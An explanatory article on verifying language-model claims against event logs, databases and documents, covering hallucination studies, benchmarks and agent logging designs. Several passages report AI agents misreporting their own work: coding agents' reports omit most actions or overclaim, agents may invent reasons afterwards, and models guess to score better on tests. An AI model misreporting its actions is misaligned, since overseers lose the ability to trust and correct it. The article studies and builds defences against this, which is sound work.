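# Checking language model assertions against records: event logs, documents and their limits

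## Claims, records and the three possible verdicts

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. People ask such models what a contract allows, whether a parcel has left the warehouse, or what the model itself did when it operated some software on their behalf. The answers contain claims. A claim is one checkable statement, such as "the parcel left on Tuesday" but not "I hope that helps." One way to check a claim is to compare it with a record, which is something fixed outside the model, such as the carrier's list of scans. The checker is whoever or whatever makes the comparison, such as a person, a short program or a second model.

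### Why the answer is poor evidence for itself

False answers from a language model usually read as smoothly as true ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The first stage of training fits a model to the distribution of text, and a sentence with the right birthday has the same form as one with any of the 364 wrong dates. The researchers show that for facts like these, which follow no pattern, the error rate after this stage depends on how many appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays there appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give that answer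 zero, the same as a wrong one, so a model tuned to do well on tests gains by guessing.

The obvious way to check a model's answer is to ask again. If it gives three different birthdays for the same person, at most one can be right. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) built a detector on this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. A wide spread is a sign of what they call confabulation, a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary. They exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data repeated a common misconception.

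Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied those cases in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 further answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first. The spread-based detector scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low scores follow almost from the definition, because these errors were selected for having no spread. A more important finding is that varying errors became much rarer from the smallest to the largest models tested (1 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), but self-consistent errors did not. Repeating a question therefore catches a smaller share of the remaining errors as models grow.

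*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested four detection scores on three benchmarks with 16 older open models. The scores separated stable answers from unstable ones at the 5% significance level in 11 of the 12 combinations of score and benchmark, and right answers from wrong ones in 6. Such scores therefore contain some information about truth, but rather more about stability.

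One can also ask the model to check its answer instead of repeating the question. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, did this with six small models that answer questions about medical images. The models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average, and the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the wrong answer was the model's own. When the answer was hidden and the model solved the problem again, it made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. Medical images are a hard case, and the same team found fewer false acceptances on everyday images. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports better results. A model shown a wrong answer from elsewhere changed it in 99% of trials when the answer had nothing to do with the question, and in 75% when it was of the hardest kind to reject. Self-checks work, but they are weakest against plausible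 falsehoods, where they are most needed. A further problem within a single conversation is that the first answer becomes part of the input for the second. In *HalluHard* (2026), GPT-5.2 repeated in later turns 20.5% of the incorrect references it had given in the first, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 3.9%.

Polling other models is of limited help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Tan and colleagues report much less overlap: of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama3.1-70B to the same consistent error. The 87% and 9.6% figures conflict less than they seem to, because the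 first covers only models that had already failed and had a few options to choose from, while the second covers all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly or less consistently. Disagreement between two models can signal an error, but finding out which one is right requires something other than their answers.

The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compares correction with and without an outside signal across arithmetic, commonsense, planning and code. Correction without one gave mixed and often negative results, while external or stronger feedback improved on the baseline in every case the survey lists. Some of that feedback came from a stronger model or from an oracle that already had the answer, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of external feedback.

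### Kinds of record

Three kinds of record cover most practical cases. An event log is a time-ordered list of each thing a system did or received. A mail server's log can settle the claim "I sent the confirmation at 14:05". A database state is the content of a database at a given moment, and it can settle "two seats are left on the 9:40 train". The third kind is a document collection, which may be as small as one warranty leaflet or as large as Wikipedia. The leaflet can settle "the warranty covers water damage".

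Different kinds of record can confirm different parts of a claim. Suppose that an assistant reports, "I cancelled your order yesterday." The shop's database may list the order as cancelled without showing who cancelled it or when, because many databases overwrite old values. The event log would include the cancellation itself and any failed attempts. Documents are less direct evidence than either, because someone had to write them, and any mistake the writer made is now part of the record.

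*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) includes simulators and executable programs, as well as databases and source documents, among the standards for checking a claim. A model's own account of its work is not a record of that work, even if somebody saves it to a file, because the account is itself model output containing more claims.

### Supported, contradicted, not found

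A claim such as "the town museum opened in 1974" can be checked against a folder of documents about the town. The verdict is *supported* if a page dates the opening to 1974, *contradicted* if a page dates it to 1981, and *not found* if the folder holds only the museum's address and ticket prices. Research papers use the same three verdicts under different names. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims that people wrote and then judged against Wikipedia, uses Supported, Refuted and NotEnoughInfo. Liu and colleagues use true, false and unknown.

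Most of the difficulty lies in choosing between the second verdict, contradiction, and the third, not enough information. One FEVER claim reads "Shakira is Canadian", and Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues advised their annotators to label such a claim NotEnoughInfo, though many readers would call it a contradiction, because a person can hold two citizenships. A sentence reporting that Canada had refused her citizenship would have contradicted the claim. To find a contradiction, a checker needs an entry in the record and a reason why the entry and the claim cannot both be true. In a database the reason is often built in, since an order has one status at a time. In prose the checker has to supply it, and people do not always supply the same one. When five annotators labelled each of 7,506 FEVER claims, their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance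 and 1 is perfect.

A checker that treats *not found* as *contradicted* will reject every true statement that nobody wrote down, while one that treats *not found* as harmless will miss much of what models invent, because records rarely contradict inventions. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and a model that describes its collection of novels anyway. A search of the documents will most likely return nothing, because nobody publishes a page to say that a shop does not exist. *Not found* therefore includes both obscure truths and complete fabrications, and telling them apart depends on how much of its subject the record covers.

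### Faithfulness and factuality

All three verdicts relate a claim to a record, which may itself be wrong. Researchers therefore separate faithfulness, an output's agreement with the source the model received, from factuality, its agreement with the world. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with a news item that gives the title of a Taylor Swift album as *1988 (Taylor's Version)* instead of *1989*. A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful to the item but false, and correcting the title to "1989" would make it true but unfaithful.

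The first summary is better for an editor checking whether a summary matches the article, and the second is better for a fan looking for the record.

The distinction took its present form in research on summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 BBC articles, each with four one-sentence summaries by neural systems and one by the journalist. Three annotators per summary marked every stretch of text that the article did not support and classed it as an intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source. For example, one system wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" when the article described Khan only as a likely candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source lacks, such as the correct year, 2016, for an election that the article left undated.

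Intrinsic hallucinations appeared in 17 to 20% of the systems' summaries and 7% of the journalists'. Extrinsic ones appeared in 63 to 72% of the systems' summaries and 73% of the journalists', who knew things about the news that were not in the article. Maynez and colleagues presumed the journalists' additions were true and had annotators check only the systems' unfaithful summaries, using Wikipedia and web search. The annotators found more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in those summaries to be wrong. If the journalists' additions were indeed true, a verdict of *not found* was evidence of error in a system's sentence but almost none in a journalist's. The systems date from 2017 to 2020, so the 90% figure is not a reliable estimate for current models.

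The two terms have since changed meaning. According to Liu and colleagues, many later authors use "intrinsic" only for a direct contradiction of the source and "extrinsic" for whatever the source cannot confirm. These senses are close to *contradicted* and *not found*. Bang and colleagues redefine an extrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the model's training data. By their definition, a model whose training data ends before the 2024 Olympics is out of date but not hallucinating when it names Tokyo as the latest summer host. Liu and colleagues try to unify the various senses by defining a hallucination as a claim that is false by whatever standard of truth the evaluator has fixed in advance.

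### Fact verification and retrieval-grounded generation

Fact verification means judging a claim against evidence. The checker usually has to find that evidence in a large collection first, and in FEVER it must also return the sentences that justify a verdict of Supported or Refuted. The need to search distinguishes fact verification from textual entailment, an older task in which the passage is supplied with the claim.

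Retrieval-grounded generation, which most of the literature calls retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), produces new claims from evidence instead of checking an existing claim against it. A search step fetches documents relevant to a question, the system adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that, unlike further training, this method leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The claims it produces may still need checking.

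### The steps of a check

Suppose a railway's assistant tells a customer, "I moved your booking to the 9:40 on Friday, and the new ticket is refundable." Checking the message takes seven steps.

1. Fix what counts as true. The railway decides that its event log settles what the assistant did, its reservation database settles which train the customer is on, and its published fare conditions settle refunds. It also decides which source prevails if two of them disagree.
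2. Secure the record. Software other than the model writes the log, and the railway keeps the fare conditions as they stood on the day of the message.
3. Extract the claims. The sentence holds three: the assistant made a change, the booking is now for the 9:40 on Friday, and the ticket is refundable.
4. Find the matching entries. The checker searches by booking number, time and fare class. An entry that the search misses looks the same, from here on, as an entry that never existed.
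5. Judge each claim as supported, contradicted or not found.
6. Interpret silence and error. If the log has no entry for the change, somebody must ask whether the log captures every change. If the fare conditions rule out a refund, somebody must ask whether they are the current ones.
7. Measure the checker. People judge a sample of the same claims by hand and count how often, and in which direction, the checker's verdicts differ from theirs.

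## Stating what counts as true, and whether it depends on the observer

The railway in the example first decided which of its records settles which kind of claim. If two evaluators decide this differently, one can mark a sentence true and the other false without either misreading anything. Liu and colleagues, in a definition of hallucination published in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, ask evaluators to write the decision down in a fixed form, with a reference world, a view and a conflict policy.

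The reference world is everything the evaluation treats as true. Formally, W = (S, H, R), where S is the set of states the world could be in, H is the set of possible histories (instructions, conversations, logs), and R is a set of rules about which states can occur with which histories. For the railway, a state is the content of the reservation database at one moment, and a history is a sequence of log entries. One rule might be that a booking changes trains only after a successful change request. If the database shows a customer on a new train and the log contains no such request, no admissible world fits both, so the railway knows that one of its records is faulty before checking any claims.

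The view V is the part of W that was available to the model when it answered. The conflict policy P determines which source prevails when two disagree. Given W and P, a truth function T takes the input x and a claim c and returns one of the three verdicts, here called true, false and unknown. An output y contains a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in y.

A claim that comes out unknown does not count as a hallucination. If W is an ordinary folder of documents, the claim that the invented bookshop Storyhouse exists is not a hallucination, because nothing in the folder rules it out. The claim is a hallucination if W is a complete register of Hong Kong's shops, with a rule that a shop missing from the register does not exist.

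Because a single false claim makes an answer count as a hallucination, long answers do worse than short ones, and a rate per answer cannot be compared with a rate per claim. If 2% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with one claim counts as a hallucination 2% of the time, and an answer with 20 claims does so 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33% of the time.

The truth function does not depend on the view. In one worked example, a model with no documents to consult answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Jon Fosse won it, so the claim is false regardless of what the model had access to. The formal text is less clear. It describes the view as the part of the world relevant to the question, and the policy as reconciling the sources inside that part, so the policy would have nothing to reconcile in the Nobel case. The examples treat the view as what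 the model can see, which is the more useful reading.

### One answer, two verdicts

Liu and colleagues open with a model that is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It answers that he is a fictional character and has no real address. If W contains both the passage and general knowledge about the real world, the two sources conflict, so the verdict depends on P.

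| Answer | If the passage prevails | If general knowledge prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes is fictional and has no real address | contains a false claim | no false claim |
| Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street | no false claim | contains a false claim |

If the passage prevails, the problem is in the second half of the model's answer. The passage doesn't indicate whether Holmes is fictional, but it gives him an address. Even then, "lives at" contradicts "has no real address" only if the checker reads the passage as a report about a real man. A teacher who set the passage as a reading exercise would want the passage to prevail, while someone hoping to post a letter to Holmes would want the other policy.

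Liu and colleagues concede that a conflict policy can be subjective, and that their test measures consistency with a stated W, not absolute truth. They argue that every evaluation already involves these choices, usually without stating them. A claim that a method "reduces hallucinations by 40%" is hard to interpret without knowing which world and policy produced the figure. They also recommend telling the model the policy in advance. Otherwise, a model that calls Holmes fictional in a reading test loses marks because its answer followed a different policy from the one used to grade it.

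These choices can be hard to apply even when they are written down. In another example from Liu and colleagues, the user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and a retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a 1933 Marx Brothers film, with no real capital. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues mark the capital and its location false but the population unknown, because nobody knows the population in the fictional world. They therefore judge the first two claims against the real world and the third against the fictional one. Judged against the real world, the population claim is also false, because a country that does not exist has no inhabitants. The answer contains a hallucination either way, but the number of false claims rises from two to three if all of them are judged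 against the real world.

### What was true and what the speaker could know

Hidden-information games show why an evaluator should store each player's view as well as the truth. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,080 games of Werewolf between language-model agents. Three of the nine players are secretly werewolves, who together kill one player each night. By day, the other players try to identify the werewolves through discussion and vote them out. A few of these other players have special powers, such as the seer, who may check each night whether one player is a werewolf.

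Only the game engine, the program that applies the rules, holds the true roles. Before each decision, separate software assembles what one player may see: the public events, that player's private observations, who is still alive, and which actions are legal. It passes this to the agent as plain data, so the agent cannot access the engine's memory. Enforcing this restriction in code is safer than instructing the agent not to look. The system logs speeches, votes and night actions, and the evaluators compare them with the true roles only after the game.

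Suppose a villager says that Player 5 is a werewolf, but Player 5 is another villager. The claim is false, so the villager hallucinated by the formal definition, even though the evidence available to that player may have strongly supported the accusation. If a werewolf says, "I am the seer," that also counts as a hallucination, although the werewolf could see its own role. Liu and colleagues want to reserve the term for wrong beliefs about the world, but their formal test applies only to claims and cannot separate a lie from a mistake. A log of what each player could see helps to separate them, because it shows that the werewolf had the correct information and the villager did not. It also reveals lucky guesses, which are true accusations that nothing in the player's view supported.

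Gao and colleagues use a third kind of data, separate from the true state of the game and each player's view of it. For each player, a program maintains probabilities about the other players' roles, using only events visible to that player. In 200 pairs of games with matching random seeds, showing these probabilities to the agents was associated with a rise in the good side's win rate from 20.5% to 39.0%. But the agents' actions agreed with the probabilities only about 21% of the time, and giving the probabilities to the werewolves alone helped the good side more than giving them to the good side alone. The team leaves the cause open, since its records of the true roles, every action and every player's view did not explain the rise.

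### Three meanings of "observer-independent"

People who call a record observer-independent may mean that any competent checker who uses it reaches the same verdict (agreement), that the party under examination did not write it (separate authorship), or that it matches the world (accuracy).

A log can be inaccurate even when checkers agree on what it shows and the assistant cannot write to it. Suppose the railway's assistant correctly tells a customer that it moved the booking at 9:15, but the log server's clock is an hour fast, so the entry reads 10:15. Every checker who compares the two will return *contradicted*, which is the wrong verdict. Receipts, which are log entries signed by the software that ran the tool, would not help, because a signature protects an entry from changes but does not correct its time.

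The other combinations occur too. An engineer's private notes may be accurate even though the engineer wrote them. The FEVER annotators sometimes disagreed on a verdict even though they all worked from the same Wikipedia, which none of the claim writers had composed for the purpose. Each property therefore needs its own test. One can test agreement by giving the same claims to two checkers, and separate authorship by finding out who has permission to write to the record. Testing accuracy requires a further observation, such as looking at the station clock.

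Some records are accurate because they determine the fact in question. A booking is for the 9:40 because the reservation database lists it there, and the position in a computer chess game is whatever the program has stored. Most logs, though, describe something outside themselves, such as a parcel leaving a building, so an entry can differ from what happened.

None of the three properties determines the choice between W and P. If the railway rules that its own log prevails over a customer's screenshot of the confirmation page, that rule favors the railway. Checkers may then agree on every verdict, but they are agreeing only on what follows from the rule.

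### HalluWorld: truth from a simulator

Accuracy is easiest to secure when the whole world sits inside a computer. In May 2026, seven of the ten people behind the definition published a benchmark on this principle. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, use three environments:

- A gridworld, in which an agent moves through rooms of squares containing keys, doors, coloured balls, fire and rising water. It has 33 levels and 839 questions.
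- Chess positions taken from online puzzles and then advanced, by default, by 14 random legal moves, so that a model cannot rely on familiar openings. There are 350 questions.
- A terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. The histories come from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, attempting 110 software tasks, with 529 questions about what happened.

The questions, which the team calls probes, come in five types. Perceptual probes are about the current observation, and memory probes are about earlier ones. Causal probes cover what an action led to or would lead to. Uncertainty probes test whether a model recognises that the evidence does not settle the answer, and compound probes combine evidence from several places. Chess has no uncertainty probes, because the board fully determines the position.

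The scoring is rule-based. A chess engine can compute whether White may legally capture the pawn on b5, and the gridworld program records whether a door is open. In the terminal, the model must reply in a set format, such as outcome=ok or outcome=fail, and a program compares the reply with the stored answer, so no person or second model has to interpret free text. But the test covers only answers to set questions and misses anything a model would say unprompted.

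Because the team controls the world, it can change how the world is presented to the model, or add conflicting information, without changing the facts. It can show the model the same room as a list of objects or as a map drawn in text characters. Some levels contain signs that contradict what the agent has observed, and the policy is that the agent's own observations take precedence.

GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall error rate in all three environments. The table shows its percentage of wrong answers when it was allowed a medium amount of reasoning before replying and the chess questions contained no misleading notation.

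| Environment | Overall | Perceptual | Memory | Causal | Uncertainty | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Chess | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | none asked | 0.0 |
| Terminal | 5.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 23.1 | 1.9 |

The type of probe a model struggles with most depends on the environment. In the gridworld, the model does worst on causal probes, but in the terminal they are among its best, and the reverse is true of uncertainty probes. Calculated from the percentages, 24 of its 31 errors in the terminal were on uncertainty probes. Claude Opus 4.6, also with reasoning, was wrong on 15.7% of terminal probes overall and 39.4% of the uncertainty probes. Reasoning time also matters, since GPT-5.5 without it was wrong on 48.3% of the chess questions. It therefore makes little sense to quote a single hallucination rate for a model without naming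 the environment and the conditions.

Both of the terminal uncertainty probes that Liu and colleagues print have the stored answer "contradicted", which does not fit their description of the terminal's uncertainty errors as failures to answer "cannot determine". One is about whether a saved model file contains updates from training, and the history shows that the script never trained anything. Some of the 23.1% may therefore be misreadings of the evidence rather than reluctance to abstain.

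The scoring also departs from the definition when the right answer is "cannot determine". A model that names the contents of a sealed room may be right about W by chance, just as a villager may accuse a real werewolf. HalluWorld still marks the answer wrong because the view did not support it. Penalising such answers is sensible, but the resulting rate mixes false claims with unfounded ones.

In one gridworld level, the agent has to work out that certain mechanisms, once triggered, stay triggered. Adding an accurate notice board that stated this rule improved results for eight of the 15 model configurations and worsened them for five. The older model o3 went from 18.8% of probes wrong without the board to 13.7% with it, and GPT-4o-mini from 28.7% to 8.8%. Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning got much worse, going from 28.4% to 42.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that written rules can disrupt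 a model's causal reasoning even when the rules are correct, but most of the configurations they tested did not show this effect.

### How much of the answer key comes from the simulator

Liu and colleagues describe the labels in all three environments as correct by construction, with no need for human or model annotation. This description is fair for the main gridworld and chess tests, because the answer comes from the program's state, and that state doesn't describe an outside world that it could misrepresent. The kit they supply for extending the gridworld is less strict, since a person walks through a level, inspects its state and types in the right answer.

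For the terminal, by contrast, GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and their answers from command histories and records of how the files had changed. It then rated each question for difficulty and for whether the supplied material gave it an unambiguous answer, and the team kept only questions with the top score for answerability. The filesystem was real and the later scoring is mechanical, but the answer key is one language model's reading of the evidence. Some questions are about things the record could not contain, such as what the next run would most likely have done if an earlier edit had used a different parameter name. The stored answer is that it would have succeeded, but the history contains no such run.

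The tested models did not always see all the evidence. Liu and colleagues call the terminal context unedited, but they removed the middle of any history longer than 60,000 characters. If the decisive line was in the removed part, "cannot determine" became the honest answer, but the answer key still listed the definite one. They also find that errors on uncertainty probes rise with the number of commands before the question. Because longer histories were the ones cut, this finding does not separate the difficulty of a long history from the effect of missing evidence.

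GPT-5.5 matched the key on 97 to 99% of the probes outside the uncertainty category, which would be very unlikely if many of the key's answers were arbitrary or much of the evidence was missing. GPT-5.5 may share some misreadings with GPT-5.4, an earlier model from the same company, but these would have to be common to explain such a close match. The scores don't give the same reassurance about the uncertainty probes, so checking a sample of those by hand would be more useful than another model's score.

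### The objection that ground truth is itself an observation

A sceptic can object that checking assertions against records only moves the problem, because somebody had to observe the world to produce the record. As Mason and Anand (2026) write in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, "Ground truth is not given; it's constructed through observation." They met this problem when scoring four small models on 200 questions, half with known answers and half with none, such as questions about invented diseases. Their first automatic evaluator, which searched the replies for matching text and signs of refusal, was right only 68.8% of the time. A replacement that combined programmed checks with a language model agreed with a human reviewer on 75 of 80 sampled items. The reviewer was one of the two researchers, and the language model was one of the four under test.

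These figures are not enough to support the objection. For instance, the first evaluator failed to recognise "not a real syndrome" as a denial. The researchers had written the questions so that they would know whether the syndrome existed. The evaluator misread the reply, but that doesn't affect whether the reply was true. HalluWorld uses set answer formats to prevent such errors.

Mason and Anand also offer a theorem. Consider a question about what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded, asked in two possible worlds. In world A the study exists, and an honest model should report its conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted rate of failure. In world B neither the study nor the researcher exists, and an honest model should decline to answer with probability at least 1 − ε. A model whose behaviour depends only on the question behaves identically in both worlds. To be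 honest in both, its probabilities for the two responses would have to add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is 1.8 when ε = 0.1. These probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, so no such model can be honest in both worlds for any ε below 0.5.

The proof is sound but rests on a strong assumption. A model is trained on text from its own world, and if Yamamoto's study had existed, some of that text might have mentioned it. Training in the two worlds would then have produced different models. The theorem applies fully only to facts that left no trace in training and that the model cannot look up.

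A second theorem lets the model consult documents but limits the supervisor. When checking an answer would take more work than the supervisor can do, the supervisor sees only the question and the answer. An invented citation then earns the same reward whether or not the work exists, so the model cannot learn from rewards for that answer when to give it. The proof covers only what the model learns from that one uncheckable answer. A model rewarded for declining whenever its documents lack support, in cases the supervisor can check, might also decline in cases the supervisor can't. The theorem also doesn't apply to many claims because they take little work to check. For example, finding out which train a booking is for takes one database query.

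Mason and Anand extend the result to chains of judges. If each judge receives only what the previous one passed on, later judges have no information that the first one lacked. They also checked the argument by machine, but they acknowledge that the specification includes two key assumptions: that fabrications have a distinguishable origin, and that a judge who sees only text has no access to that origin. The machine check therefore confirms that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but doesn't test whether they describe real systems.

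The paper's own exceptions provide the best reply to the objection. The theorems concern a supervisor who has only the model's text or lacks the resources to look further. Mason and Anand exclude systems that give the judge the original material, a trace of what the model retrieved, or a cryptographically protected record of a claim's source. They recommend grounding answers in external sources whose origin people can verify. Their experiments support this. A signal based on how widely the models spread probability over possible next words was useful for most questions but backwards for citations, because the models produced invented references more confidently than real ones. Looking up the references corrected this. When the system could verify 30% of its outputs, adding the lookup raised accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8%, a small gain because few of the questions concerned citations.

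The objection is partly right, because somebody chose the log's fields and set its clock, and no record of outside events guarantees its own accuracy. But checking claims against an imperfect record is still useful as long as the record's errors have different causes from the model's. Suppose a model gets 10% of its claims wrong, a log gets 1% of its entries wrong, and the errors are unrelated. Both will be wrong about the same claim 0.1% of the time, so at most one claim in 1,000 will be false and still receive the verdict *supported*. If the log copies the model's account, the figure is 100 in 1,000. Separate authorship helps keep the errors unrelated, but the model and the log can still share errors if both depend on the same faulty timetable.

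Mason and Anand add that if outsiders see only a model's text, only the system's owner can verify the model's honesty, and that tamper-evident logs help outsiders only if the owner releases them. The railway's log, for example, may be separate from its assistant but still belong to the company the passenger is complaining about.

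## Keeping an event log that the model does not write

If the railway's assistant wrote its own log, a line such as "09:15, moved booking 8812 to the 9:40" would be one more claim to check, and it could repeat any mistake in the message to the customer.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' reports with logs of what the agents did. A coding agent is a system in which a language model edits files and runs commands by itself. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a program and supply its arguments. The agent writes its own plan and final report, but the surrounding software records the calls as they happen. In 5,851 sessions of developers at work, the final report referred to about one call in eleven. Sessions with a log averaged 65 calls, so a short report has to omit most of them and can still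 be true, but someone who has only the report cannot tell what is missing. A language model that read only the reports could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even though it only had to name types of action, such as reading or writing.

Reports can also be wrong about what they do mention. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 coding-agent sessions for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer wanted. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), 22.58% of these episodes involved inaccurate self-reporting. This figure does not measure how often reports are inaccurate, because it is a share of the episodes rather than of all sessions.

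### What an entry needs

Each field in an entry settles a different part of a claim. The railway's entry for the change of train might look like this:

| Field | Content | Claim it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | conversation 4471 | "I did it during this chat" |
| Tool | change_booking | "I changed your booking" |
| Arguments as executed | booking 8812, Friday, 9:40 | "You are on the 9:40 on Friday" |
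| Result or error | success | "The change went through" |
| Time | 09:15:02 | "I made the change at 9:15" |

The arguments need the most care, because they can change between the model's request and the program that acts on it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) describes how the software around the model converts the arguments to text, a wrapper passes them to an interpreter, the operating system forwards them, and the receiving program parses them again. It reports that the command tool of one coding agent, Claude Code, altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences (character codes that usually begin with a backslash) or long text. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error 80.7% of the time. A log that copied the model's request would then list a command that never ran, so the entry should record the arguments as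 the receiving program got them. A short request like the railway's is much less likely to be altered, since it contains no code.

The result field has to distinguish a call that failed from one that never started. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026), a logging tool for agents, uses two yes-or-no flags, "executed" and "ok". Both are true when the tool finishes normally, and both are false if the server rejects the request before running it. If the tool runs and reports an error, or the server crashes during the call, only "executed" is true. A crash is harder to interpret than a reported error, because the railway's server may have moved the booking just before it failed. The entry then supports neither "I moved your booking" nor "nothing has changed", so somebody has to check the reservation database.

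The program that carries out the call, or a separate program that every call must pass through, should write the log entry. The time should come from that program's clock, and the agent should not have permission to change the file.

### Capturing calls outside the agent

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe a system at Oracle that investigates faults in databases. At each step the agent fills in a form with what it intended, what it observed and what it concluded. Vispute and Kadam want these fields because two agents can make the same call for different reasons, and a log of calls would not show the difference. They also concede that the agent may invent a tidy reason afterwards. So they add three loggers that the agent does not control:

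- A proxy, which is a program placed between the agent and its tools, copies every request and every response. It works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software.
- A command logger notes each command that the agent gives the operating system, with its arguments and the time, just before the command runs.
- A file watcher notes when files in the agent's working folders appear, change or disappear.

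The agent can read these logs but cannot alter them. After the session, a separate script, the reconciler, compares them with the agent's list of steps. It looks for logged calls that the agent left out, steps with no matching logged call, and differences in the tool's name or arguments. It then gives the session a fidelity score between 0 and 1.

Vispute and Kadam give an example of a mismatch from their own deployment. The agent reported a search in the region Montreal, but the request it sent contained "region=Ashburn". The search took place and the tool's name was right, so only a comparison of the arguments exposes the error. The log doesn't show why the agent wrote Montreal or which region it should have searched. The five components they list for the fidelity score cover missing calls, invented calls and tool names, but none explicitly covers arguments. Unless one does so implicitly,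 a report with the wrong region could still get a perfect score.

Vispute and Kadam do not report how often such mismatches occurred. They present a plan for evaluating the system but describe the full results as work in progress, so their paper supports the design only by argument and example.

The loggers also miss whatever does not pass through them. The command logger writes its entry before the command runs, so it cannot show whether the command succeeded. If the agent starts a script that contacts a website, the command log will contain the script's name, but all three loggers may miss what the script sent. Maxwell, whose tool also relies on a proxy, states that the log is complete only if the agent has no way around the proxy, such as direct access to the command line or a built-in web tool. Maxwell tested the proxy on 40 calls, ten for each of the four outcomes above, and it sorted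 all of them correctly. All 40 calls went through the proxy, so the test does not cover agents that have another route.

### Deriving all state from the log

Most systems store the current state in one place and write the log in another. A program changes the booking in the database and then adds a line to the log, and if it crashes in between, the two disagree. Event sourcing, an established pattern in database design, removes the second copy. The program only ever adds events to the log, and it computes the state from them. If s₀ is the empty state, eₙ is the nth event and f is the rule for applying an event, then

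sₙ = f(sₙ₋₁, eₙ).

Suppose the railway's first event creates booking 8812 for the 9:10, and the second, at 9:15, moves it to the 9:40. The state is "9:10" after the first event and "9:40" after the second. Nobody edits the state directly, so every value in it comes from an event.

A checker can also stop the calculation at the time a statement was made. If the assistant said at 9:14 that the customer was on the 9:10, the state at 9:14 supports that statement even though the current state contradicts it.

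*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) applies the pattern to a whole agent in an open-source system called ActiveGraph. ActiveGraph's log includes the agent's goals, its requests to the language model, the model's replies and the tool calls. Each event is recorded with an identifier, its type, its content, the time and the component that produced it. Most events also link to the event that triggered them, so a reader can trace a result back to its origin.

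Recomputing the state would normally fail at the model calls, because a model may answer the same question differently the second time. ActiveGraph therefore stores each reply with a fingerprint of the complete request. During a replay, it looks up the fingerprint and reuses the stored reply. In strict mode it also runs the surrounding program again and stops at the first event that differs from the log.

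ActiveGraph's bundled demonstration researches three companies and produces 671 events, including those from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. One of its results is that Northwind Robotics' revenue grew by 28%, and links lead from this statement to the document, the supporting evidence and the model call. Two runs gave identical logs, but that was a weak test because all the replies were prerecorded. *ESAA* (2026), an earlier design of the same kind for coding agents, reports that replay reproduced the final state in two projects, with 49 and 86 events.

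Software writes the entries in a log like this, but the model supplies some of their content. The Northwind entry shows that the model drew the 28% figure from a particular document, but not that revenue grew by 28%. A checker can treat an entry as independent of the model only if its content came from another source, such as a tool's response.

The computed state is also reliable only for things the system controls. If a clerk moves the booking by hand in a separate reservation database, the log has no event for it, and the computed state still shows the 9:40. Nakajima adds that replay takes longer as the log grows, and that changing the format of events is difficult once old ones are on disk. Nakajima does not claim that the design makes agents more accurate.

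"Append-only" is a rule that the software follows, so a person with access to the file might still change a line. Hashes and signatures make such a change detectable.

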